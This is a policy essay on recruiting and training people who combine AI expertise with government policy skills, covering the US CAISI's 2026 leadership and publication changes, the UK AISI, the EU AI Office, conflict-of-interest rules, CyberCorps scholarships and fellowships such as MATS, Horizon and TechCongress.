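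His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term. Soon after he arrived, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and didn't explain why.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity that directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for testing models. The order let the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. The officials were worried about misuse of advanced models, according to Gizmodo's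 *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The halt was only partial at first. On 17 July, NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed the same month. Both covered foreign models that their developers had released, or were about to release, for anyone to download. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, though Trump had told it to study them in his own AI plan.

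CAISI's advice also seems to have had little influence. In June, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds. Fall's office had apparently tested one of them a few days earlier, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle between senior White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of cyber vulnerabilities across agencies, without naming CAISI as a participant, NDTV reported.

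Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House ousted him, but the administration gave no reason, so a planned exit is still possible. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent head "in the coming weeks".

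It had still not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press published its report. Two anonymous former officials said the government had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Critics feared the White House could alter or suppress findings the industry disliked, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

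It isn't clear how CAISSI will fit with the Super Intelligence Force, a group of four officials Trump named in October. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

### What the comparison can't prove

AISI and CAISI differ in budget, mandate, pay, citizenship rules and political system, so nobody can tell how much each difference matters. AISI may attract good people because it has money, stability and freedom to publish, but the comparison doesn't show that CAISI would do the same if it had them.

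Some of the evidence doesn't fit this story. AISI has an interim director too, Adam Beaumont, who used to be a senior AI official at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. CAISI has still attracted excellent people. Transformer reports that many consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. But he and some of the others joined before the events of 2026, so their presence doesn't show that CAISI could recruit them now.

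NIST could use its own records to check whether the year's events hurt recruitment. It advertised technical posts in February, before Burns's removal, and could compare the number of applicants, their work-test scores and the share who accepted offers with the figures from its next round of hiring. A fall would show that recruitment had suffered, but wouldn't separate the effect of the leadership changes from that of the publication halt. By late September CAISI had no vacancies, so the comparison wasn't yet possible.

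### The hiring drive, the cuts and the US Tech Force

CAISI is a small part of the federal government's attempt to recruit technical people. Biden's October 2023 executive order also began a drive to hire AI specialists across all agencies. By July 2024 the White House reported more than 200 hires, including people on temporary fellowships.

There seems to be no public count of how many are still in post. The 2025 cuts probably hit them hard, because many who joined in 2024 would still have been on probation the following spring. Lawmakers later questioned the loss of nearly 500 federal technology employees, according to PYMNTS, a figure that isn't limited to AI specialists. The near-collapse of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service shows that experienced teams also suffered.

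Agencies should therefore report years of service as well as the number of hires. In an invented example, 200 specialists join the government. If all of them stay for four years, it gets 800 years of work. If 120 leave after one year and the other 80 stay for four, it gets 120 + 80 × 4 = 440 years, or 55% as much, even though the number of hires is the same.

The Trump administration announced its own recruitment scheme, the US Tech Force, through the Office of Personnel Management in December 2025. It aims to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for two-year terms. In a hearing that PYMNTS covered, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked how the government could recruit for it when it had fired technologists the year before and many were nervous about working in government. So far, the published evidence includes a target but no count of people in post.

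Subramanyam's concern seems reasonable, because an applicant who knows someone dismissed in 2025 will take a promise of a two-year job less seriously. The government could regain some trust by guaranteeing several months' pay to any Tech Force member it dismisses early for reasons other than misconduct or poor work. It would pay nothing unless it made such dismissals.

### The EU AI Office

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the EU AI Office can offer recruits work whose findings can lead to a fine. It has still struggled to recruit, including in its long search for a head of its safety unit.

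Its contracts are part of the difficulty. The European Commission recruited many of the office's technology specialists as contract agents, who can normally stay for at most six years. Permanent officials usually have to pass an open competition, which can take more than a year and mostly tests general skills. A machine learning engineer might spend three years learning to build a case that stands up in court, three years using that knowledge, and then have to leave. By then she would be very valuable to the companies she had investigated.

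This arrangement tends to put permanent generalists in charge of temporary specialists who have the technical knowledge. The appointment of Matthieu Delescluse, a career official, to head the unit fits this pattern. His appointment may work well enough if he listens to his engineers, but an engineer who hopes to run the unit one day has reason to doubt that she could. The Commission could hold a competition for AI specialists that includes a practical test in evaluating a model, and give permanent posts to those who pass.

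### Fixed terms, permanent posts and slow hiring

A fixed term makes it easier to persuade someone to leave a company, but it also means replacing people more often. The table below shows the share of time that a fully trained person holds a post, assuming that newcomers are experienced engineers who need six months to learn how the institute and the government work.

| Length of stay | Months to refill the post | Share of time empty | Share of time with a trained person |
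|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9 | 27% | 55% |
| 2 years | 3 | 11% | 67% |
| 5 years | 9 | 13% | 78% |
| 5 years | 3 | 5% | 86% |

When people stay two years and hiring is slow, a post has a trained person in it barely half the time. Faster hiring raises that to 67%, but persuading people to stay five years raises it to 78%, even if hiring remains slow. An institute that recruits people for a tour of duty should therefore start working on renewal well before the term ends.

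A two-year post that either side can renew, with an option to make it permanent, would probably suit most recruits. Few people who leave a frontier company want to commit to government for life, but some will find they like the work. The option has to come early, ideally after a year, because a good engineer will start talking to other employers about six months before her contract ends.

Slow hiring does more harm in AI than in most fields. Strong candidates often have other offers that expire within weeks, so an agency that takes nine months will lose them and hire from those who are left. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, describes federal hiring as "slow and bureaucratic" in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, so the complaint isn't partisan. Direct-hire authority removes some steps but not security checks. An institute can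 reduce the delay by letting recruits start on unclassified work, such as building tests for models that anyone can download.

### Senior posts without management duties

In most civil services, people move up by managing larger teams and budgets. A gifted tester who wants a promotion has to spend less time testing, and may leave for a company where senior researchers can keep doing research.

The US government's ST (scientific and professional) and SL (senior level) posts are a partial solution. They are for senior specialists whose main job isn't to manage. IFP suggests that CAISI use them, because senior researchers and team leads need pay above the top ordinary grade. An institute could reserve a few of these posts for people in combined roles, who are valuable because they work on both a test and the rule that depends on it.

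The job description for a senior specialist without management duties should list the decisions on which she must be consulted, because she may lose the right to attend the meetings where managers make them. It should also include supervising one or two juniors, because supervision capacity is often what the institute lacks most.

### Freedom to publish

The halt in publication may have been a bigger loss for CAISI's staff than it seems. The biologists Scott Stern studied gave up about a quarter of their pay for scientific freedom. At that rate, someone who would work for $150,000 with that freedom would want $200,000 without it. That is just over the federal pay cap, so CAISI couldn't fully make up the loss with a raise. The estimate is rough, partly because CAISI's staff may have kept some choice over their research.

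Publications also help people find their next job by showing what they did. A tester whose reports are all secret has to rely on references from colleagues instead. Publishing matters most to people on fixed terms and to academics who hope to return to a university.

Some secrecy is necessary, because a full account of how a model helped someone break into a network could help others do the same. AISI also withholds a lot, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported giving the NSA a role in testing but still asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that published findings help outside researchers and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models had warned American businesses about security flaws.

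A sensible rule would let staff publish their methods and overall scores by default, while reviewers remove anything that would help an attacker. The reviewers should have a deadline of perhaps 30 days and give written reasons for blocking a report. Candidates need to know the rule before they accept the job. AISI's quick publication on Mythos suggests that a security review needn't take months.

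### A real say in decisions

CAISI's experience in June is discouraging for anyone who hopes to influence policy with good evidence. Its staff tested a model days before the government restricted it, and their results apparently made little difference. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer it would be good for the United States to be able to do what AISI does.

AISI has no more formal power than CAISI, but its people are closer to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the national cybersecurity agency. So the reported plan for CAISSI to answer to a White House office isn't necessarily a mistake. But the centre could become dependent on the White House without gaining influence there, particularly if it can't publish results that officials would rather ignore.

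Congress could make the centre more secure. No statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, so a president can change them at will. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June, would put them into law and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. Transformer suggests that this stability might help it attract talent. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, State and War as alternatives. One reason to move it is that NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose purpose of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety.

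Even a statute that protects jobs can't make a president read a report. It might still help to add a modest requirement that whenever the government restricts or clears a model the centre has tested, the responsible official records how the test results affected the decision. Staff would then know whether their work had mattered, and leaders who had ignored a clear warning would have to say so in writing.

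### Moving between government and companies

Most people who know how to build frontier models learned at a handful of companies. Since AISI doesn't get details of how those companies train their models, staff who have worked at one can help it decide what to look for. Government experience is valuable to companies too. A senior official from Trump's first term has joined Anthropic's board, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, praised his experience of technology, public service and governance in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*.

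The drawback is a loss of independence, or at least the appearance of one. A tester may go easy on former colleagues or on a company she hopes to join. Critics can find conflicts even when nobody owns any shares. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a senior adviser to Biden, brought in staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and these staff had ties to a non-profit whose funder was also a major investor in the company. The link is indirect, and people can support a policy because they think it is right, but the article shows how easily such links can discredit a government's work.

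Governments have four main ways to manage conflicts, and US federal law uses all of them.

Disclosure requires officials to list their investments, outside jobs and other financial ties so that an ethics officer can spot conflicts of interest. The most senior officials' reports are public, while those of most other staff are confidential. Candidates give up only some privacy, but disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it.

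Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that would affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver or the holding is very small. A federal employee who tests AI models and owns shares in OpenAI would have to sell them (divest) or avoid working on OpenAI's models, and probably its rivals' too. An employee who has to sell can apply to postpone the capital gains tax by moving the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds.

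Recusal means staying out of particular cases. Federal ethics rules generally bar new employees from cases involving a company they worked for in the past year, unless an ethics official decides otherwise. If three of an institute's ten senior testers came from the same company, the other seven could still test that company's models.

A cooling-off period limits what people can do after they leave government. Under section 207 of the same title, former officials can never represent a new employer to the government on a specific case they personally worked on. The most senior officials also can't lobby their old agency for at least a year. Neither rule stops a tester from taking a research job at a company whose model she tested the month before. The EU's rule is broader. For two years after leaving, officials must tell their institution about any new job, and it can forbid one that conflicts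 with its interests.

### How strict the rules should be

The case for strict rules is stronger in AI testing than in most government work. Testers handle unreleased products and may learn valuable secrets. Outsiders often can't check their findings, especially classified ones, so the public has to trust the testers. A company could also reward a friendly official with a job years later without having promised it, and no prosecutor could prove the job was a reward.

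But strict rules exclude or deter the people with the most relevant experience. A ban on anyone who had worked for a frontier company would have kept out Christiano as well as Burns. Divestment can also be expensive. Hogarth sold his Anthropic stake after joining AISI. The company was valued at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and may soon reach $900 billion. At that valuation, shares worth $10,000 in early 2023 would be worth $2.25 million, before accounting for dilution from new investment.

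Few investments grow like that, and a fair sale price already includes the growth that buyers expect. Divestment should therefore mainly deter people who are more optimistic about their company than the market is, though many employees probably are. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell quickly, so an institute could let a recruit start work on other companies' models while she sells hers.

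A long ban on working for AI companies afterwards would deter more people. Suppose an engineer who could earn $295,000 at OpenAI takes a two-year government post and then has to spend a year without AI work. The ban costs her $147,500 for each year of service, which is more than the $140,000 salary in the earlier example. If the government wants such a ban, it should pay her while it lasts. Paying her $140,000 for that year would add 50% to the salary cost of a two-year post, but 20% to that of a five-year one.

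Full disclosure, divestment and a year's recusal from a former employer's cases seem worth the burden for most testers. After leaving government, they should be free to take technical jobs, but not to use confidential information or lobby their old colleagues. An official who can decide whether a model goes on sale should face a longer, paid ban, because a company would gain much more from influencing her.

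Directors are harder to fit into these rules. If the White House doubted Burns's independence, it could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic for a year instead of removing him. But he would then have had to leave the most important decisions of his first few months to a deputy, because Anthropic's models prompted them. That is a reason to choose a director from outside the companies and hire the companies' former staff one level below, as long as the government tells candidates this before they give up their jobs.

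## Educating people in both fields

An employer that can't hire people with both kinds of knowledge may have to train them. Going by what employers told Barnes and MATS, a short course may teach a policy specialist enough about AI, but an engineer has to work in government to learn much about how government works.

### What each side has to learn

An engineer first has to learn what each kind of legal text does. In the United States, a statute gives an agency its powers, a regulation uses those powers to bind companies, and guidance explains how the agency interprets the rules. To make a regulation, an agency normally has to publish a draft, invite comments, answer the important ones and defend the final version if a company sues. An engineer who proposes an excellent test after the comment period has closed may have to wait years for another chance. She also has to know that a law can create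 an office without funding it, because Congress usually votes on the money separately.

A good exercise is to give engineers one sentence of California's SB 53 and ask them who wanted it, who tried to weaken it, who enforces it and what evidence a judge would accept as proof that a company had broken it.

A policy specialist needs to be able to judge claims about AI models, though she doesn't need to train them. If a company reports that its model gave no dangerous answers to 100 test prompts, she should know that a model that fails 3% of the time would still get this result about once in 20 such tests (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%), and that it would give 30,000 dangerous answers to a million dangerous requests. She should also ask how the company chose the prompts, whether the model had seen them in training, and how hard the testers tried to get round its safeguards.

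Evaluations probably deserve the most time in such a course. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of technical research, and six of the ten rated most promising concerned better tests of dangerous capabilities. This is only weak evidence about what to teach, since the survey was about where to spend research money and as few as three people rated some of the top areas.

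### What needs practice

Statistics and legal procedure can be taught in a classroom. Some evidence comes from CyberCorps, a programme funded by America's National Science Foundation (NSF) that pays for cybersecurity degrees in return for government work. According to NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026), only 14% of graduates who had recently finished their service said their employer had sent them for training in basic skills that the programme hadn't taught. But most of those graduates had technical jobs. People in combined roles also have to know when a minister will stop listening, or whether a tester has really tried to break a model, and learning this takes practice.

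Oregon State University's cybersecurity students spend a year in a security centre modelled on a teaching hospital, where professionals supervise them as they protect schools, local governments and non-profits. An AI centre could provide similar practice by pairing policy and engineering students to test a chatbot that a city wants to buy, write two pages for the official who has to sign the contract, and answer her questions. The policy student would see how much rewording a prompt can change a score, while the engineering student would learn that an official may have to decide before the results are conclusive. The centre would need experienced supervisors, however, who are already scarce.

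Universities can't offer much experience of frontier models. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, note that academics who have access to specialised AI chips typically have between one and eight, while industry researchers may have thousands. Students can still learn how to evaluate models by practising on open-weight ones, but they would need a placement at a company to learn how it decides whether a model is safe to release.

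### Comparing the routes

A joint degree suits students who haven't yet specialised. MIT's master's in technology and policy takes about two years, and a doctorate such as Carnegie Mellon's in engineering and public policy usually takes four or more. People with jobs can take short online courses in AI safety and governance from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit. An employer can also pay mid-career staff to spend several months learning the other field.

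The table gives rough costs for someone who already earns $140,000, the government salary in the earlier example. The degree costs are based on the Iowa Board of Regents' figure for a CyberCorps scholarship at Iowa State University, about $50,000 a year for tuition and a stipend. The lengths are illustrative, and the last column is a judgement.

| Route | Length | Salary lost, or paid during study | Tuition and stipend | Best suited to |
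|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short course | 50 hours | $3,500 | Little or nothing | Policy staff who have to question technical claims |
| Paid conversion | 6 months | $70,000 | Varies | Experienced regulators or engineers changing roles |
| Master's degree | 2 years | $280,000 | $100,000 | Students who haven't specialised |
| Doctorate | 5 years | $700,000 | $250,000 | Original research, for example on verification |

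The stipend replaces part of the salary students give up, and a 22-year-old gives up much less than someone in mid-career. For mid-career professionals, a second degree is usually a very expensive way to learn what a few months of paid study could teach.

Six months of paid retraining looks like the best value when it goes to regulators from other fields. They already understand policy and need to learn only AI safety, which is the quicker of the two to learn. An engineer should start with a course, then spend most of the six months posted to a legislative committee or a regulator.

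Results are harder to compare than costs. People who choose a joint degree were probably interested in policy already, so their later jobs don't prove that the degree changed anything. A list of employers isn't much evidence either, because a graduate at OpenAI could work in model testing or in sales. A funder should ask each programme what share of its graduates have a job combining AI safety and policy two years later, and what the share is among applicants who narrowly missed a place.

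Patrick Kelly's career shows that the route can work. He took a master's in public policy at George Washington University on a CyberCorps scholarship and became the director of critical infrastructure policy at a federal bank regulator. He has led a seminar on cybersecurity governance since 2012. But he is in the programme's Hall of Fame, so he is not a typical graduate.

AI safety is also beginning to appear in ordinary courses. An AI research institute with staff from three universities is using CyberCorps money to develop six courses on AI and cybersecurity, including one on alignment (making models behave as intended). Each course can run for ten weeks or less. A department can add a course like this to an existing degree much faster than it can create a new degree.

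### How CyberCorps works

CyberCorps is the best existing test of a service scholarship, in which a government pays for a degree and the student agrees to work for the government afterwards. The program pays tuition and a stipend for up to three years. At Oregon State University, the stipend is $27,000 a year for undergraduates and $37,000 for graduate students. Recipients have to start an approved government job within 18 months of graduating and stay for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. If they don't, the money becomes a loan, with interest from the day they received it.

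Each university has to place at least 70% of its scholars in the federal executive branch. A special legal authority helps by letting agencies hire the graduates without a competition and later make them permanent employees.

NSF reports that 95.3% of graduates have found approved jobs, but that figure excludes 410 who were still looking in October 2025. Including them lowers the rate to about 88% (4,724 of 5,369). The rate is approximate because the yearly rows in NSF's table don't add up to its totals. Of the graduates who started a first job between 2015 and October 2025, 82% did so within six months of graduating.

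In the programme's evaluation, 72% of supervisors said its graduates were better than other employees in similar jobs. Some of this difference must come from selection rather than teaching, since scholars compete for places.

It is less clear how many of them stay in government. In a survey of people who had finished their service between one and eight years earlier, 48% had spent less than three years in their first position. But a promotion to a different position counted as leaving the first one, even with the same employer, so many of the 48% may still be civil servants.

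The programme is fairly expensive. Iowa State's grant provides $3.7 million for 24 master's students, or about $154,000 each. If each studies for two years and then serves for two, the government pays about $77,000 per year of service on top of the salary. That is more than the $50,000 pay supplement in the earlier example, though it also buys a degree. The true cost depends on how many would have joined the government anyway. In CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*, some participants said they had always wanted to join the government, while others had never considered it and needed a way to pay for their education.

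### What happened to the graduates in 2025

CyberCorps depends on the government having jobs to offer, and there were signs of trouble even before President Trump returned to office. The programme's job fair had two students for every agency representative in January 2024 and 2.8 a year later.

Agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services began withdrawing job offers in February 2025, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). The National Security Agency, which has employed more CyberCorps graduates than any other employer, was under a hiring freeze. *Letter to SecDef re Cyber Service Academy* (2025), from Senator Gillibrand's office, warned that graduates of a similar Pentagon scholarship, which costs over $100,000 per student per year, would probably go to private companies instead. The federal government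 as a whole hired 116,912 people in 2025, 55.6% fewer than the year before, according to Pew figures in Black Engineer's *New Hiring Initiatives Target Early-Career Talent*.

In July, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the service side of the programme, advised scholars to "get creative" in their job search and reminded them that jobs with government contractors don't count. About 250 scholars organised to seek relief. One student at Indiana University told Route Fifty, "I don't ever want to work for the government again." The student expected to owe $150,000 on top of more than $100,000 of undergraduate debt.

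The government responded late. During the autumn shutdown, OPM promised a mass deferment of the 18-month deadline, CyberScoop reported. OPM said that no scholars had yet been required to start repaying, according to MeriTalk. OPM presumably meant those caught by the freeze, since NSF's table lists 170 graduates in repayment over the programme's history. NSF paused new enrolments that autumn and lifted the pause in January 2026.

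By April 2026, OPM was recruiting cybersecurity specialists, including CyberCorps scholars, through the US Tech Force (MeriTalk, *OPM Opens Applications for New Cybersecurity Role*). In August, it set a goal for at least a third of the government's outside hires to be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*). This should help if agencies actually hire people.

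The damage could outlast the freeze. Scholars need recommendations from their professors, and a former White House official told Route Fifty that professors may stop nominating students if they think the students will end up in debt. Students choosing a degree in 2027 will probably also hear from scholars who were left in debt.

### An AI version

NSF has already extended the programme to AI under the name CyberAICorps. MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* lists the 14 universities that won the first grants in July 2026. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service* requires students who focus on AI to take at least four AI courses and two in cybersecurity.

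Those minimums don't mention policy, so a graduate could know how to protect a model from theft without knowing who can make a company do it. Universities can add policy courses, and a scholarship meant for combined roles should require at least two, one on how agencies make rules and one on what an evaluation can prove. It should also require a summer in an office that writes or enforces rules.

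Scholarships could also train more people than the government will hire. If 14 universities each received the largest possible grant, $2.5 million, they could support about 230 scholars at Iowa State's cost per student. That is more than the 160 full-time AI jobs Brookings counted in federal listings since the start of 2025. CyberAICorps scholars can also take cybersecurity jobs, but people on a scholarship purely for AI governance would have far fewer jobs open to them.

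The students suggested to CyberScoop that a scholarship be offered only when a job exists for the recipient. CSET has also urged the government to reduce uncertainty about hiring. An agency could name a funded post when it makes the award, though a later Congress could still cut the funding. The contract should therefore pause the 18-month period during any hiring freeze and cancel a recipient's debt if an agency withdraws a written job offer.

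Cancelling the debt would cost less than it seems, because the government has already spent the money and gives up only the repayments. The objection is that some scholars would use a freeze to take better-paid jobs, but the government could require proof that they had applied for suitable posts. It could also accept a wider range of employers, such as state regulators and non-profits that audit AI companies for a government.

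Even a well-designed bond won't retain the strongest candidates. CyberCorps graduates from 2020 to 2025 earned an average of $84,587, while OpenAI offers early-career researchers $295,000. The difference would repay a $100,000 scholarship in about six months, before tax. Only about 3% of CyberCorps graduates have had to repay, but presumably few of them had offers that high. A service scholarship is therefore more likely to bring in capable people who couldn't otherwise afford the degree than to keep the strongest candidates away from frontier companies.

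Klyman and colleagues suggest a different model, the State Department's Critical Language Program, which has taught thousands of students languages useful in public service. An AI equivalent could pay for a summer of intensive study in each student's weaker field. A summer costs far less than a degree, so the government would lose little if some students never came to work for it.

### Building a profession across universities

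The Public Interest Technology University Network tries to create something like a recognised profession for people who use technical skills for the public good, so that graduates don't have to explain to each employer what they can do. New America, a Washington think tank, convenes the network, which began in 2019 with 21 universities. Members get grants for things like new courses and student projects. A network like this can help professors who want to teach across departments, despite the hiring and grant penalties they can face.

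The numbers of members and courses only measure activity at universities. Better evidence of a profession would be employers asking for the qualification by name and graduates still doing the work ten years later.

Cybersecurity education is further along. The National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency set standards for university programmes and officially designate those that meet them. In 2024, more than 150 people attended workshops to write a similar standard for AI and cybersecurity. That standard now covers securing AI systems and using AI for defence. One training centre that grew out of a CyberCorps project has 543 member institutions and has offered courses to 2,381 teachers.

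The class of 2025 had officially approved degrees, a special hiring authority and a network of over 100 universities, but none of this protected them, because most of the scholars were training for one employer. Doctors and accountants can find another hospital or firm if theirs stops hiring. AI governance will be a safer career when regulators, companies, audit firms and non-profits all hire for it, and universities can't make that happen alone.

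### One person or a team

Some people doubt that it is worth training individuals in both fields, because an employer could instead put specialists together and add a few people who can translate between them. Klyman and colleagues recommend this kind of "team science" for AI research in universities. Their example is Google DeepMind, which combined experts in machine learning, chemistry and other fields to produce AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures. They add that universities would have to change how they give credit and award tenure, because the present system favours individuals.

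An institute that requires each hire to excel at both machine learning and policy will leave many posts empty, which is a reason to build teams of specialists from each field instead. If one applicant in 20 is excellent at machine learning, one in 20 is excellent at policy, and the two are unrelated, then 2,000 applicants will include about 100 of each but only about five who are excellent at both.

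The argument against relying on teams of specialists is that they can miss mistakes that take knowledge of both fields to notice. In the earlier hospital example, neither the engineer nor the policymaker did their own job badly, but only someone who knew enough about both the model and the doctors could see that the engineer had compared the wrong things.

A translator could catch that mistake, but she can become a bottleneck. If five engineers and five lawyers deal with each other directly, 25 pairs of people have to understand each other. If everything goes through one translator, there are only ten pairs, which prevents a lot of confusion, but nobody can tell when she gets something wrong, and the arrangement collapses when she leaves. A team needs at least two translators, and its specialists need a short course that teaches them enough to notice when an answer makes no sense.

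Teams are better than one person trained in both fields for work that takes months and needs depth, such as building a cyber evaluation or preparing an enforcement case. An enforcement case needs an engineer whose results will hold up when the company's expert challenges them, and a lawyer who has argued such cases before.

One person who knows both fields is better than separate specialists when there is no colleague to ask or no time to ask one. A negotiator in a standards meeting has to know immediately whether a proposed change to a test would make it useless. A legislator may have only one adviser for all of technology. The first draft of a threshold also benefits from having one author, because each choice about the test affects the legal wording, and specialists would have to pass the text back and forth.

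An institute of 30 people might therefore want 24 specialists and six people in combined roles. Some of the six will leave, but that needn't be a complete loss. The Atlantic Council's *Building talent and institutional readiness* argues that people who leave programmes like CyberCorps for companies take an understanding of government with them and become informal translators between government and industry. The institute will still have to replace them, so it should always be training one or two of its specialists in the other field.

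## Running fellowships that lead to jobs

A fellowship lets a candidate and an employer try each other out before either commits. An engineer who wants to move into policy would otherwise have to resign, compete for a post in a field where nobody knows her work, and hope she likes it. A fellowship pays her while she finds out. If it goes badly, she has lost a year at most, and she can probably still go back to engineering.

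A fellowship mainly saves the employer supervision time. To use invented numbers, suppose a think tank hires ten juniors, and four are wrong for the job but stay for a year. Those four use up four years of supervised places. If all ten had come as fellows for three months first, the four would have used up only one year. A donor often pays the fellows' salaries too, so the host contributes little except attention.

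The trial has to be long enough for the employer to judge the candidate. Hiring managers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision. Yet some wanted a four-week trial purely for hiring, which would let them see four or five times as many people. Both requests make sense, because four weeks may be enough to see whether someone fits into a team, but it takes much longer to see whether they can choose good projects for themselves.

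### From application to job

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, places specialists in AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and Washington think tanks. Its 2027 round begins with written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Applicants generally need to know their technology well but don't need policy experience.

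From January to March, the new fellows take a part-time remote course on how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. It ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet people who work on technology policy. In April and May they choose which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get more than one offer. Horizon pays them once the placement begins, but the host directs and supervises their work.

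This order protects both the fellow and the office. The fellow can keep her job during the course and needn't resign until an office has agreed to take her. The office chooses her itself instead of having to accept somebody else's judgement.

Selection is difficult even for a programme with plenty of data. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection over five cohorts and found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got a place but were almost uncorrelated with mentors' later ratings. The information in the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Mentors rate only the people who got in, though, and someone who got in despite a poor coding score probably had other strengths, so the test may look less useful than it is. Still, it makes little sense to spend long deciding whether an applicant ranks 118th or 125th.

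For combined roles, a programme could use a test that resembles the work. It could give applicants a ten-page evaluation of a model and two hours to write one page about it for a legislator's adviser. An engineer and a former committee staffer could both mark the page.

At the end of the fellowship, the fellow needs a reference that employers believe. The hiring managers wanted mentors to fill in a standard form covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Ordinary academic references are little help. MATS quotes the complaint that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A form would help only if mentors were willing to give low marks, and MATS's mentors do seem willing, since their average rating is about 7.3 out of 10. But MATS also found that ratings of different qualities mostly rise and fall together, so the form may record one general impression several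 times. Employers would probably learn more if mentors also gave an example of each quality.

### Research programmes and placement programmes

Fellows in research programmes such as MATS spend about three months on a project with a mentor. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs similar fellowships on governance questions.

Placement programmes such as Horizon put fellows into offices that already work on policy. TechCongress sends technologists to advise members and committees of Congress, where they research policy, write legislation and prepare hearings. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and also places them in federal agencies. In Europe, Talos trains people in AI policy and helps them find placements at think tanks, for example.

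The table gives the size of each programme's 2026 cohort. Pay is for 2027 at MATS and Horizon and for 2026 at TechCongress. Horizon's 2026 cohort was its largest so far, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job notice *Senior Program Associate*. TechCongress wanted up to 20 fellows, split evenly between the two parties' offices, and its *Where They're Serving* reports that it placed 15.

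| Programme | Fellows | Pay | Length | Reported destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 120 | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | 12 weeks, with a possible extension | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety |
| Horizon | 35 | $78,000, $130,000 or $190,000+ a year, by experience | 6 months for juniors, otherwise 12, sometimes renewable | Over 90% went into full-time policy or government work |
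| TechCongress | 15 | $73,500 or $96,750 a year, by experience | 10 or 12 months | 30 of 123 became full-time congressional staff |

The pay differences are large enough to affect who applies. TechCongress's higher rate, for people with at least eight years of work or postgraduate study, is $33,250 less than Horizon pays someone with three years of relevant experience. The lower rate is paid for ten months, so an early-career fellow receives $61,250. MATS has become more generous, offering $5,000 a month for ten weeks in its autumn 2026 round.

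The programmes' figures aren't comparable, because each programme counts different jobs. MATS includes work at AI companies. Horizon counts policy and government work, apparently on any subject. The TechCongress figure, about 24%, leaves out everyone who went to a federal agency, a think tank or a company. It looks much the worst of the three, but it is the most useful for judging whether a fellowship will give Congress permanent technical staff.

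An engineer who wants a combined role should usually choose a placement to gain experience of government. A policy specialist may get more from a research programme, provided her mentor works on something like evaluations. Hiring managers told MATS in interviews that placement in real policy work was far more valuable than a policy project done in isolation. Before a fellow arrives, a host can check that the placement involves real policy work by asking who will use her work and what decision it will affect. If nobody can answer, she will probably spend three months writing a report that no official reads.

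### How many fellows would have entered anyway

MATS reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni worked in AI safety, but the figure for pre-2026 alumni is 75%. If 2025 graduates make up a third of the second group and the earlier alumni are still at 80%, only about 65% of the 2025 graduates work in the field. They have had less time to find jobs, so this needn't mean the programme has got worse. Horizon's figure has also fallen. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an earlier donor profile by Founders Pledge, put the share who stayed in policy and public service at 100%.

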